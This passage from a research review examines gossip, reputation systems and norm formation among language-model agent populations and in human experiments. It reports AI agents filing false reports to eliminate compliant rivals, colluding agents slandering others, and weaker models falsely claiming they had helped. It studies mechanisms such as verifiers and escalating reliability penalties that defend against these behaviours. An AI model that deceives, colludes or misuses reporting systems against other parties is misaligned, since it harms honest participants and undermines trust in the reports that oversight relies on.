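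Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with altruistic agents. This matters because every agent refusing to help remains an equilibrium even with gossip. A population needs a minority of helpers to leave that equilibrium, and the altruistic agents may be that minority.

Altruists alone were not enough to sustain cooperation. Populations without RepuNet had the same mix of prosocial and self-interested agents, and their cooperation still fell to between 9% and 19%. But the objection does limit the finding, because RepuNet does not show whether a population of purely self-interested agents would ever build a working reputation system. ALIGN is better evidence on that question, although its agents were self-interested only because they were instructed to be.

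The two studies also found very different rates of cooperation for the same model. In a prisoner's dilemma without gossip, GPT-4o Mini agents cooperated 91% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' endless version and 9% of the time in RepuNet's version. The payoffs, instructions and length of play all differed. Zhu and colleagues used five agents, each of which played only four times. Cooperation in populations without RepuNet declined over many rounds, so a test that stopped after four might have missed much of the decline.

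### Agreeing on the norm by vote

The designers of all these experiments had already decided what counted as good conduct. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues studied whether agents could work out a useful norm for themselves. Their agents shared a fishery and chose how much effort to put into fishing. The fish stock recovered more slowly when few fish remained. Each agent had to consume a fixed amount every round, so it could starve if it caught too little. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

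Gupta and colleagues didn't give agents a formula linking their choices to their payoffs, because they worried that a model might recall a standard answer from its training text instead of working one out. Agents had to learn from their catches and from short summaries of what a few others had done and earned, which the researchers call social learning. Each agent could also propose a rule in ordinary language, and the group voted on which to adopt. Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, but they could not gossip or exclude anyone.

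Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs in each condition. When fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the 50-round limit, significantly longer than every other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Several smaller models survived longer with selfish starting beliefs, because groups that started out altruistic sometimes caught too little and starved. When fish grew back slowly, the smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs.

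To find out which part of the system mattered, Gupta and colleagues removed social learning, voting or both in three of the models. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only social learning lasted 17.6, and those with only voting lasted 27.1. The researchers compare some of these figures with an average of 20.98 rounds, which they don't clearly define. Judging by the sample sizes, it probably covers all four conditions. If so, groups with both social learning and voting lasted about 23 rounds, fewer than groups with only voting.

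They suggest that agents with selfish beliefs may have copied others who did well in the short run by overfishing. Their statistical test is weak, though, because it compares selfish groups that could only vote with all groups that could only vote, rather than with selfish groups under the full system. Voting also helped some models much more than others. With voting alone, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32.3.

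These results fit what happened when ALIGN's agents lost the agreed meaning of their signals, though they are not direct evidence about gossip. In both cases, agents did better when they had an explicit common standard. A group can learn through gossip who took 20 fish, but that helps it enforce a norm only if members agree on whether 20 is too many.

### Instructions, training data and scale

Zhu and colleagues compared agents with and without gossip, but they also gave the two groups different instructions. They warned donors in the gossip group that the recipient's message would stay in the log and might affect how others treated them, and told donors in the other group that nobody else would learn what they did. Some agents may have cooperated because of the warning rather than the messages they read. A fairer test would keep the warning but withhold the messages or attach them to the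 wrong agents.

The instructions also covered how to reason about the game and included the question "Would deviating at this step improve my total expected payoff?" The version used for the main results also described how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues removed that description in one test and the agents' reflections in another. DeepSeek's reasoning mode still helped 100% of the time in both cases, and o4-mini stayed at 97% or above. The weaker models were much less stable. Gemini rose from 60% to 91% without the description and to 98% without reflections, while Kimi-K2 fell from 73% to 46% without the description and to 0% without reflections. A designer using such models would have to test the exact instructions the agents will receive.

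The donation game and the prisoner's dilemma are also standard textbook examples, so the models may have seen them in training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation may depend partly on ideas about reputation and punishment learned there. This matters less if designers only want agents that cooperate, but success in a familiar game is weak evidence of how agents will behave in an unfamiliar one. Gupta and colleagues avoid part of the problem by hiding the payoffs in their fishery, where most populations collapsed within about 50 rounds.

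Larger populations would also make ALIGN's log much longer, and every agent reads all of it. If each pair meets once, nine agents produce 36 messages, but 1,000 agents produce 499,500. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing the log separately and retrieving only the messages about an agent's current partner. That would make the system practical, but to judge whether the partner's past refusal was justified, an agent would also have to search for messages about the agent who was refused, unless a retrieved message explained the refusal.

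Developers have since released more capable models than the ones in these experiments. If the difference between DeepSeek's two modes holds for newer models, better reasoning will make agents follow their incentives more closely, which would increase cooperation only where agents benefit from a good reputation and reduce it elsewhere. Cooperation would be hard to sustain among agents hired for a single task with a known end, because the reasoning models almost never helped when they knew which round was last. A designer could make the end uncertain or carry reputations over from one task to the next, so that an agent's conduct always has consequences for it later.

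## What happens when agents lie or use exclusion against rivals?

People lie more in gossip when they compete with one another, but most of what they report is still true. Language-model agents were much less truthful in an experiment by Ye and Steinhardt, where a single report could remove a competitor. Some filed so many false reports that the system removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as rule-breakers. Weighting each report by the reporter's record repaired much of the damage, but it relied on a central platform.

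### When a lie benefits the gossiper

Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, modelled when gossipers should be expected to lie. A gossiper knows whether a target is cooperative and tells a receiver, who is about to deal with the target and believes what it hears. The gossiper takes no part in their game but has a stake in how each of them does. Its own payoff is

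V_r × (receiver's payoff) + V_t × (target's payoff)

V_r and V_t are positive for allies, whose success helps the gossiper, and negative for rivals. The gossiper tells the truth if that gives a larger sum than lying would.

Suppose the receiver can help the target in a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, but will donate only if it thinks the target is cooperative. The gossiper is mildly allied with the receiver (V_r = 0.2) and the target is a rival (V_t = −0.2). If the target is cooperative, the truth would lead to a donation, which is worth −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 to the gossiper, so the gossiper lies. If the target is a cheat, the truth prevents the donation, so the gossiper is honest. The gossiper calls the rival a cheat in both cases, so the receiver learns nothing from the accusation. If the target is a friend (V_t = 0.2), a donation is worth 0.8 to the gossiper, so it praises the friend whether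 or not the friend is cooperative.

A gossiper with no stake in either party is indifferent between truth and lies, like the recipients in Zhu and colleagues' proof. The model leaves out what happens if the receiver later discovers a lie, and it leaves out the option of staying silent, which the victims in Ali and Miller's work chose because they could profit from a listener's ignorance.

Wu and colleagues found only a few experiments that bear on these predictions, but the results were consistent with them. In one, by Peters and Fonseca, participants lied twice as often when they competed. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (Giardini, Vilone and colleagues, 2021) reports that this had no notable effect on how much people trusted each other.

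Giardini and colleagues ran an experiment with 160 students in Valencia. Participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, then spent five minutes sending each other ready-made messages about who cooperated. They repeated this in new groups. Finally, two randomly chosen leaders picked teams for a more profitable game. In half the sessions, only the team that contributed more was eligible for payment from that game.

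Senders could begin a message with "I know that" or "Someone told me that". The table compares what they wrote with what they had experienced or heard.

| Opening | Truthful | False | No basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know that" | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| "Someone told me that" | 56% | 39% | 5% |

The last column covers senders who had never played with the target, or had received no message about it. Messages attributed to someone else were false much more often, which fits Conte and Paolucci's theory that a rumour is a safer way to spread a lie. Some of the false messages may have been honest disagreements, because the researchers counted a target as cooperative only if it gave more than the group's average.

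When the teams competed, people who contributed more also sent a larger share of truthful messages. They had a reason to, since leaders could identify generous players only if reputations were accurate. However, contributions explained only about 6% of the variation in truthfulness across the whole experiment, so a player's generosity was a weak sign of honesty.

### What self-serving gossip does to a group

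Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022) write in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* that most lies in Peters and Fonseca's experiments were exaggerations meant to punish cheats or help the listener. They built a simulation to study more selfish gossip. In each round, agents met in pairs, cooperated or defected, and told their current partner about their previous one. All agents started with roughly a 50% chance of cooperating, then became more or less willing to help each individual based on what they experienced and heard.

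The simulation compared three kinds of gossip with a version in which agents relied only on their own experience. Truthful gossipers reported what had happened. Self-serving gossipers always said that their previous partner had defected. Venting gossipers reported real defections but kept quiet about cooperation.

When agents met at random, truthful gossip did no better than experience alone, and the other two kinds did much worse. The result for venting shows that even true gossip can damage cooperation if nobody passes on good news. Truthful gossip raised cooperation only when most agents were already inclined to cooperate. When most were inclined to defect, it spread bad news faster and lowered cooperation.

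These differences almost disappeared when agents could choose their partners. Cooperation rose from 15–25% to 85–90%, whatever the motive for gossip. Agents that got on well kept choosing each other, so they depended less on gossip. Another likely reason is that self-serving gossipers accused everyone alike, which lowered all reputations without greatly changing who ranked highest. Lies aimed at particular rivals could change the ranking, but the model did not include them.

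Testori and colleagues also assumed that agents believe all gossip equally and never learn who is lying. Their results therefore apply to gullible groups, and probably overstate the effect of dishonest gossip on agents that check what they hear.

### Does a second opinion help?

Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, gave participants a way to check gossip. The 234 participants in Budapest played a prisoner's dilemma with the same kinds of messages (faces) and ratings as in Samu and colleagues' experiment. They also gained money for every point by which their average rating exceeded the average of a small group of rivals, and lost the same amount for every point below it. The amount was 20 forints per point in some sessions and 2 in others.

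In some sessions, a participant who had received a message about someone could ask for a second opinion on the same person. In the control sessions, the second message was about a new person.

Participants sent more negative messages about rivals than about others, even after accounting for how the rivals had behaved. Cross-checking removed this bias when competition was weak but not when it was strong. Cooperation averaged 31% with cross-checking and 42% in the control sessions, though there were only four sessions of each kind, so part of the gap may be chance.

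Cross-checking may have failed because it left participants with less information. They sent 74% of the messages they could have, compared with 95% in the control sessions, partly because nobody could give a second opinion unless asked. A second opinion also replaced news about somebody else and often contradicted the first. Participants became more cautious and gave each other lower ratings, averaging 37.5 instead of 47.9.

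In this experiment, stronger competition encouraged cooperation more than slander. Cooperation averaged 44% when ratings were worth more and 32% when they were worth less, while the bias against rivals did not grow significantly. But participants could only lower a rival's rating, not remove the rival from the game.

Without any prompting, participants also took negative messages more seriously the better they rated the sender, and largely ignored those from people they rated poorly.

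### Removing a rival with one report

Ye and Steinhardt tested what happens when language-model agents can remove each other. They used three environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

- In the marketing environment, agents advertised products and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. Their norms came from Meta's advertising policies and included a ban on deceptive claims.
- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. The norms came from OpenAI's policies.
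- In the fishery, agents shared a lake that held up to 3,000 fish, and each could take up to 100 per round. The norms came from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

Half the agents in each population were meant to comply with the norms and half were not. In some runs, the researchers produced the non-compliant half by using models that had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the three environments. In others, they used prompts that told agents to win at all costs, hinted that they could misuse the reporting system, or openly told them to misuse it.

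At first, any report immediately removed the agent it named, and that agent earned nothing for the rest of the run. Agents could see who had been removed but not who had reported them, and an agent that made a false report faced no consequences.

With the specially trained agents, this system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot environments. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse reports. They filed more false reports when the researchers increased the amount of bad training data. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly. The number of competitors made no significant difference.

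The comparison slightly overstates the harm to agents designed to behave well, because Ye and Steinhardt counted an agent as compliant if it committed no violation during the run. That would include an agent not designed to behave well that the system removed before it broke a rule.

In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, and the system removed violators faster than compliant agents. This is probably because the agents had different interests in the two settings. An advertiser gains votes when any competitor disappears, honest or not. In the fishery, removing an agent that takes too much helps far more than removing a moderate one. The stock can regrow by at most 225 fish in a round (calculated from the growth formula), so an agent that takes 100 uses up almost half of that.

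This did not make the fishery safe. When the researchers told agents to win at all costs, without mentioning reports, the agents reported indiscriminately, even though accurate reporting was still in their interest. False reports eliminated most of the population within three rounds.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared this system, which they call Naive, with four alternatives that also rely on agents to report violations and use removal as the penalty.

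- Checked: a small language model, the verifier, reads the norms, the reporter's reason and what the accused agent did in the last three rounds. The system removes the accused only if the verifier is confident that it broke a norm.
- Backfire: this works like Checked, but if the verifier rejects a report, the system removes the reporter.
- RepVote: each agent has a reliability score based on its past reports. When it reports someone, its score is added to a running total for the accused. The verifier examines the case only once the total reaches 2/3.
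- EscRepVote: this works like RepVote, but false reports lower an agent's reliability by more, and each one counts for more than the last.

Under RepVote, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has a reliability of

(α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

With α = 2 and β = 1, a new agent starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces f with a growing penalty:

(α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

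The table shows what happens to an agent that files two false reports and no valid ones, with k = 3.

| False reports | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/6 = 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/12 = 1/6 |

After an agent makes two false reports, triggering a check takes two reports with that agent's weight under RepVote and four under EscRepVote. The agent would need four valid reports to get back to 2/3 under RepVote, but 18 under EscRepVote. A liar therefore loses influence quickly but stays in the environment unless other agents report it.

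The growing penalty matters most for agents that mix true and false reports. If half of an agent's reports are false, its reliability score under RepVote settles at 0.5, however many reports it files. Counting each false report three times would make the score settle at 0.25 instead, whereas under EscRepVote the score keeps falling towards zero.

The same formula eventually silences honest agents that make occasional mistakes. If 5% of an agent's reports are wrong, its reliability is about 0.68 after 100 reports, slightly above where it started, but drops to 0.54 after 200 and keeps falling. Runs of 15 rounds are too short to show this. A system meant to run for months would need to let old mistakes expire.

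### The comparison over twelve settings

Ye and Steinhardt tested four kinds of non-compliant agent in three environments and averaged eight runs for each of the twelve combinations. Their score measures how well a mechanism separates violators from compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and a mechanism would score 2 if it steadily removed violators at twice the rate of compliant agents. The best result in each row is in bold.

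| Environment | Non-compliant agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Trained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing | Told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Trained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
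| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Trained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

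EscRepVote came first in four settings, second in seven and third in one. Backfire came first in five, sometimes by a wide margin. It did best when agents had been encouraged to misuse reports, because each rejected report removed its author. But it also removed honest agents when they made a mistake or the verifier wrongly rejected their reports. With trained agents in the chatbot environment, it did worse than chance.

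A designer who expects frequent, blatant abuse might therefore prefer Backfire. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote for designers who don't know what kind of agent they will face, because its lowest score was 1.77. Their advice seems reasonable, though some of the differences are tiny and the averages come from only eight runs.

A mechanism can score well and still remove innocent agents. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism removed compliant agents at half the rate of Naive while catching the same share of violators. The compliant agents it did remove lost everything they could have earned in the remaining rounds, and agents cannot appeal or return under any of the five mechanisms.

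### Why lies did less damage in ALIGN

Dishonest agents caused much less trouble in ALIGN, the system in which agents post messages about donors to a public log. Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that helped no one, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most of the language models tested, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders.

In another test, donors could post their own accounts of what they had done, including false ones. Most models still cooperated. The strong reasoning models also stayed largely honest, while weaker models sometimes refused to help and claimed they had helped, which reduced their own earnings in the long run.

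Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to agents that compared public messages with their own experience and discounted those that didn't match. In the donation game, no pair meets twice, so an agent can't check a report about a partner against past dealings with that partner. But it knows when an accusation against itself is false and can see in the log who made it. It can then distrust the accuser's other messages, much as Samu and Takács's participants discounted negative messages from people they rated poorly.

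A successful lie also did less harm in ALIGN than under Naive. If one ALIGN donor believes a false accusation, the victim misses a single donation of 5 points, and the next donor decides for itself. Under Naive, a false report in round 3 takes away all the victim's earnings from the remaining 12 rounds, and no other agent can choose to keep dealing with it. ALIGN's agents withdrew their help gradually, which left time for contrary evidence to appear.

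The incentives also differed. An advertiser gets a share of the votes that a removed competitor would have won, but an agent in the donation game doesn't receive the donations that a slandered agent misses. ALIGN also had only two colluders, while half of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's populations were non-compliant. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

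The ALIGN test also used a lenient measure, because regular agents can out-earn the colluders on average even if false accusations substantially reduce some regular agents' earnings. A stricter test would compare each falsely accused agent's earnings with what it would have earned if nobody had lied.

### Is the repaired system still decentralised?

In EscRepVote, agents look for violations, and a platform stores the reliability scores, runs the verifier and removes the offenders. This is closer to a website that acts on users' complaints than to a group whose members warn and avoid one another. Even Naive needs a platform to remove offenders.

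The agents save the platform some work, since it only has to examine conduct that somebody has reported. EscRepVote also used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight of the twelve settings, because it ignored many reports from unreliable agents. In the other four, it used 6% to 71% more.

The arrangement depends on the verifier. Ye and Steinhardt chose a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, so that verification takes little compute. If the verifier wrongly rejects a true report, the violator stays and the honest reporter loses reliability, so its later reports count for less. Some norms may also be hard for the verifier to apply. For example, it may be unable to tell whether an advertisement is deceptive without facts about the product that the posts don't contain. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could also target the verifier directly, but they did not test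 this.

Agents would not need a central verifier if they could check the evidence themselves, as the go-betweens do in Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues' network. But checking the evidence this way does not help when a norm requires judgement.

Each agent could instead keep its own reliability score for every reporter, based on which reports matched its experience. The agents might then disagree about whom to believe as well as about who misbehaved, and private disagreement caused cooperation to break down in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. A group that wants to avoid both a central judge and such a breakdown would do better to limit the damage any one report can do, for instance by making exclusion partial or temporary until several independent witnesses agree.

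## Do agent populations settle on harmful or pointless norms?

In most of the experiments on learning and language-model agents, the designers decided in advance what counted as good conduct. Those experiments show how well agents enforce a sensible norm, but not which norms they would enforce if left to themselves. Boyd and Richerson's model and Centola and colleagues' model both predict that agents could end up enforcing a harmful norm.

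There are three separate claims here: that a harmful or pointless norm can arise without anyone imposing it, that it can last, and that sanctions make it last. Supporting the third requires an experiment that compares the same norm with and without sanctions. There is good evidence that arbitrary conventions arise and last among language-model agents, and that people sometimes punish useful conduct, but much weaker evidence that sanctions keep bad norms in place.

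### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a list without knowing what its partner will pick. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024) with populations of 24 language-model agents, using ten letters as the names. Both partners gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings, but it didn't know who its partners were or that it belonged to a larger group.

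Populations built on each of the four models tested agreed on one letter, in about 15 rounds for three of the models. Populations of 200 agents also agreed. Once everyone used the same letter, they usually kept using it, because an agent that tried another would lose 50 points with almost every partner.

The choice of letter was less arbitrary than it looked. When Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M, agents with no history picked each letter about half the time. Yet populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 populations did so in 36 of 40. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations chose M in 26 runs, which could be chance.)

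The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. They nearly always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent plays M while its partner plays Q, then switches to Q while its next partner plays M. It has failed once with each letter, and it goes back to M 85% of the time. If the letters are reversed, it goes back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore gets slightly more matches, and each match makes agents repeat M, until the whole population adopts it.

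Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must also test groups of agents for bias, because testing agents in isolation can miss it. But the bias had appeared by an agent's third choice, after two meetings. A developer could have found it in a single agent by giving it invented histories of meetings, as the researchers did when they looked for the cause.

This experiment tests conventions without gossip or exclusion. Agents could not report a partner or refuse to play with one, and a mismatch penalized both partners equally, regardless of which one had departed from the usual letter. An arbitrary pattern can therefore arise and last without any enforcement. If a group that practises ostracism keeps a pointless norm for years, that alone doesn't show that ostracism is the reason.

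### How many dissenters it takes

Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and made some agents always use the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Agents in the population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
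| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%, but these results give no general figure for language models. The results also depend on the set-up. Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings, which probably made them easier to convert, and for the other models the researchers counted only conversions within 30 rounds. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and they differ so much that I wouldn't apply any of the numbers to a newer model.

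A small committed group could move a population away from a bad convention or impose one on it. Neither happened here, because the conventions were letters and no letter was better than another.

### Fines for people who contribute

Experiments on people come closer to harmful norms, because they include sanctions against conduct that helps the group. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a public goods game in fixed groups of four for ten periods. Each member received 20 tokens per period, and each token contributed to the pot paid every member 0.4 tokens. In one version, members saw what the others had contributed and could then fine them anonymously, spending 1 token to take away 3.

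In every city, some participants fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had themselves. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities participants fined these contributors as heavily as they fined free riders. The table gives average contributions, out of 20, in six of the cities.

| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
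| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Average contributions were lower in cities where participants fined contributors more (rank correlation −0.90).

It isn't clear that these participants were enforcing a norm. That would require them to expect low contributions from one another and disapprove of anyone who gave more. Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is the more likely motive in most cities. Free riders couldn't see who had fined them, but they could guess it was a generous member. There was strong evidence in seven cities that people punished contributors more after being fined. Some participants may also have disliked anyone who stood out, which would be closer to enforcing a norm, but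 the experiment can't separate the two motives.

The results also don't show that fines trapped groups in a bad pattern. Contributions stayed low for ten periods in Athens and Riyadh, but they were also low there without fines, and without fines they fell almost everywhere. Fining contributors seems to have kept contributions from rising rather than made them collapse. Low contributions may also have partly led to the fines, since cities that later fined contributors heavily had lower contributions from the first period, before anyone had paid a fine.

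Among groups in the same city that started at the same level, contributions in the remaining periods were about 1.3 tokens lower for each additional point of average punishment for contributors. This is a correlation, but it is some evidence of an effect because differences between countries can't explain it.

Exclusion may be less prone than fines to this kind of misuse in public goods games. A group that expels a generous member loses that member's contributions, which it could still receive after a fine. Nobody in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment excluded their group's highest contributor. This protection disappears when members compete, as Ye and Steinhardt's advertising agents did.

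### Punishing a dissenter one agrees with

Centola and colleagues' model assumes that people who comply under pressure will press others to comply in order to look sincere. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested this assumption with a wine tasting. Each student tasted three cups. A and B held the same wine, and C held that wine with vinegar added. On a screen, students saw computer-generated ratings that seemed to come from four other tasters, who praised A and rated B even lower than C. After the student's own rating, a fifth simulated taster gave A and B the same mark.

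Of 51 students, 27 rated B below A. Some of them may have preferred the first cup, since 11 others rated B above A. Everyone then graded the other tasters' ability. Students who had sided with the majority graded the dissenter lower than the majority when the grades were public, but higher when they were private. Students who had not sided with the majority favoured the dissenter in both cases.

A second experiment replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless academic text, supposedly by a Harvard professor. Students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.6 out of 4. Those who graded it publicly, after seeing four others praise it, gave it an average of 2.7. As in the wine experiment, those who had joined in the praise marked down a dissenter in public, but in private they graded the dissenter about the same as everyone else.

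Enforcing a norm can also succeed in hiding a person's doubts about it. In a third experiment, students read about someone who had praised the text and guessed what that person privately thought of it. Their average guess was 7.7 out of 10 if the person had also marked down a critic, and 6.3 if not. However, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2019) point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that audiences are often alert to this motive, so people who enforce a norm to hide their doubts will sometimes fail.

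The experiments show that people can sanction others over a norm they don't believe in themselves. They don't show that such a norm would arise or last, because the researchers invented the majority opinion and each session ended after one set of grades. Giving a bad grade also had no downside for the grader, and Willer and colleagues expect that people would do it less if it did.

The majority opinion also had to be believable. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised wine with vinegar in it, but the students ignored them and rated the untainted wine at 3.8 and the tainted wine at 2.8. A norm that does obvious harm may therefore be harder to establish through majority opinion than one whose harm is uncertain or delayed.

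### A taboo on a harmless berry

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), groups of eight reinforcement-learning agents gathered berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps and then cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then an agent had usually eaten many other berries, so agents without a rule to guide them never learned which colour to avoid.

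Other populations had a taboo. An agent that ate the poisonous berry looked a different colour to the others, who could punish it by firing a beam. The agent that fired lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had broken the taboo, the agent that fired also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In a third set of populations, eating one particular harmless berry also changed an agent's colour.

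At first, agents with two taboos broke them more often and punished one another more than agents with one taboo did. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. They also avoided the poison better throughout training. Köster and colleagues suggest that the useless taboo gave agents more practice at punishing, and agents could learn to comply only once others punished reliably.

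Populations with two taboos earned more total reward than those with one only in the middle of training, most clearly in the third and fourth of ten equal stages. The group loses 20 points each time an agent is punished for a harmless act, which may have cancelled out the gain from avoiding poison. Punishment remained more accurate with two taboos, however. Some populations with one taboo went back to shooting agents that had done nothing wrong, which lost the group 55 points a shot, while populations with two taboos did not.

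An agent that hadn't learned which berry was poisonous couldn't tell the useful taboo from the useless one, because breaking either had the same visible effect and punishing either earned the same reward. I expect these agents would have enforced a taboo on the most nourishing berry just as readily, though Köster and colleagues didn't test one. The researchers, not the agents, chose the forbidden berries and built in the reward for punishing. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to enforce a pointless rule when rewarded for it, but not that they would invent one.

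### Complaints on Moltbook

Moltbook shows agents outside an experiment. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes it as a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, with topic communities called submolts, votes on posts and a reputation score called karma. Most of its members have other jobs, such as personal assistant or coding agent.

*MoltNet* (2026) grouped similar posts from 189 submolts into 861 clusters and had a language model judge whether typical posts from each cluster showed a clear norm. The model found one in 406 clusters (47%), and 130 submolts (69%) had at least one such cluster. But a recurring kind of post reflects a norm only if members expect it and disapprove of departures from it. Agents might instead post alike because they run on the same models or have similar instructions.

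The study then checked whether agents disapproved of machine-readable commands, such as instructions to "mint" something, that had spread into submolts devoted to other subjects. Agents discussed the commands in 30 of the submolts where these appeared, and complained at least once in 21 of those 30 (70%). Agents also discussed the commands in 60 submolts where none had appeared, and complained in 30 of those (50%). The difference could be due to chance, and a single complaint in a busy community is weak evidence of a shared norm. Posting commands was also a recurring pattern, so it may have been normal in some submolts even if it drew complaints in others.

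*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm. If agents do share a norm against such posts, it is a useful one. But the study had no record of what agents did after reading the replies, so it can't show whether the objections changed their behaviour. Both studies measured what agents wrote, which is closer to the open criticism Wiessner recorded than to ostracism.

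### Testing whether exclusion protects a bad norm

No agents in these studies excluded a member for breaking or questioning a harmful norm. Earnings among Wu's learning agents were less equal when gossip reached everyone, and Ye and Steinhardt's agents removed rivals who had followed the norms. But in both cases the designers' norms were sensible, and the harm came from how agents applied or abused them.

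A small change to the naming game would allow a direct test. Suppose matching on Q still pays 100 points but matching on M pays only 60. A population that uses M is then in a pathological equilibrium, because everyone would be better off with Q but an agent that switches alone loses 50 points at each meeting. If a fraction s of the others use Q, switching is worthwhile when

100s − 50(1 − s) > 60(1 − s) − 50s

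or when s is above about 42%.

If agents could tell each other who uses which letter, and refused to play with anyone who uses the other one, dissenters would be cut off from the agents they need to persuade, which should protect M. But refusal would also spare dissenters the loss from each mismatch. If a refused meeting has a payoff of zero, Q becomes the better choice when 100s > 60(1 − s), or when s is above 37.5%. Agents that calculate their payoffs might therefore abandon the bad convention sooner with exclusion, while agents that copy what they see, as Ashery and colleagues' agents mostly did, might keep it longer.

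Experimenters could start some populations with no history, to measure how often the worse convention arises, and others with M, to measure how long it lasts. They could run both kinds with and without letting agents refuse to play, to measure the effect of exclusion. To see whether agents punish objectors as well as offenders, they could add an agent that always plays M but tells the others that Q would be better, and count how many stop playing with it.
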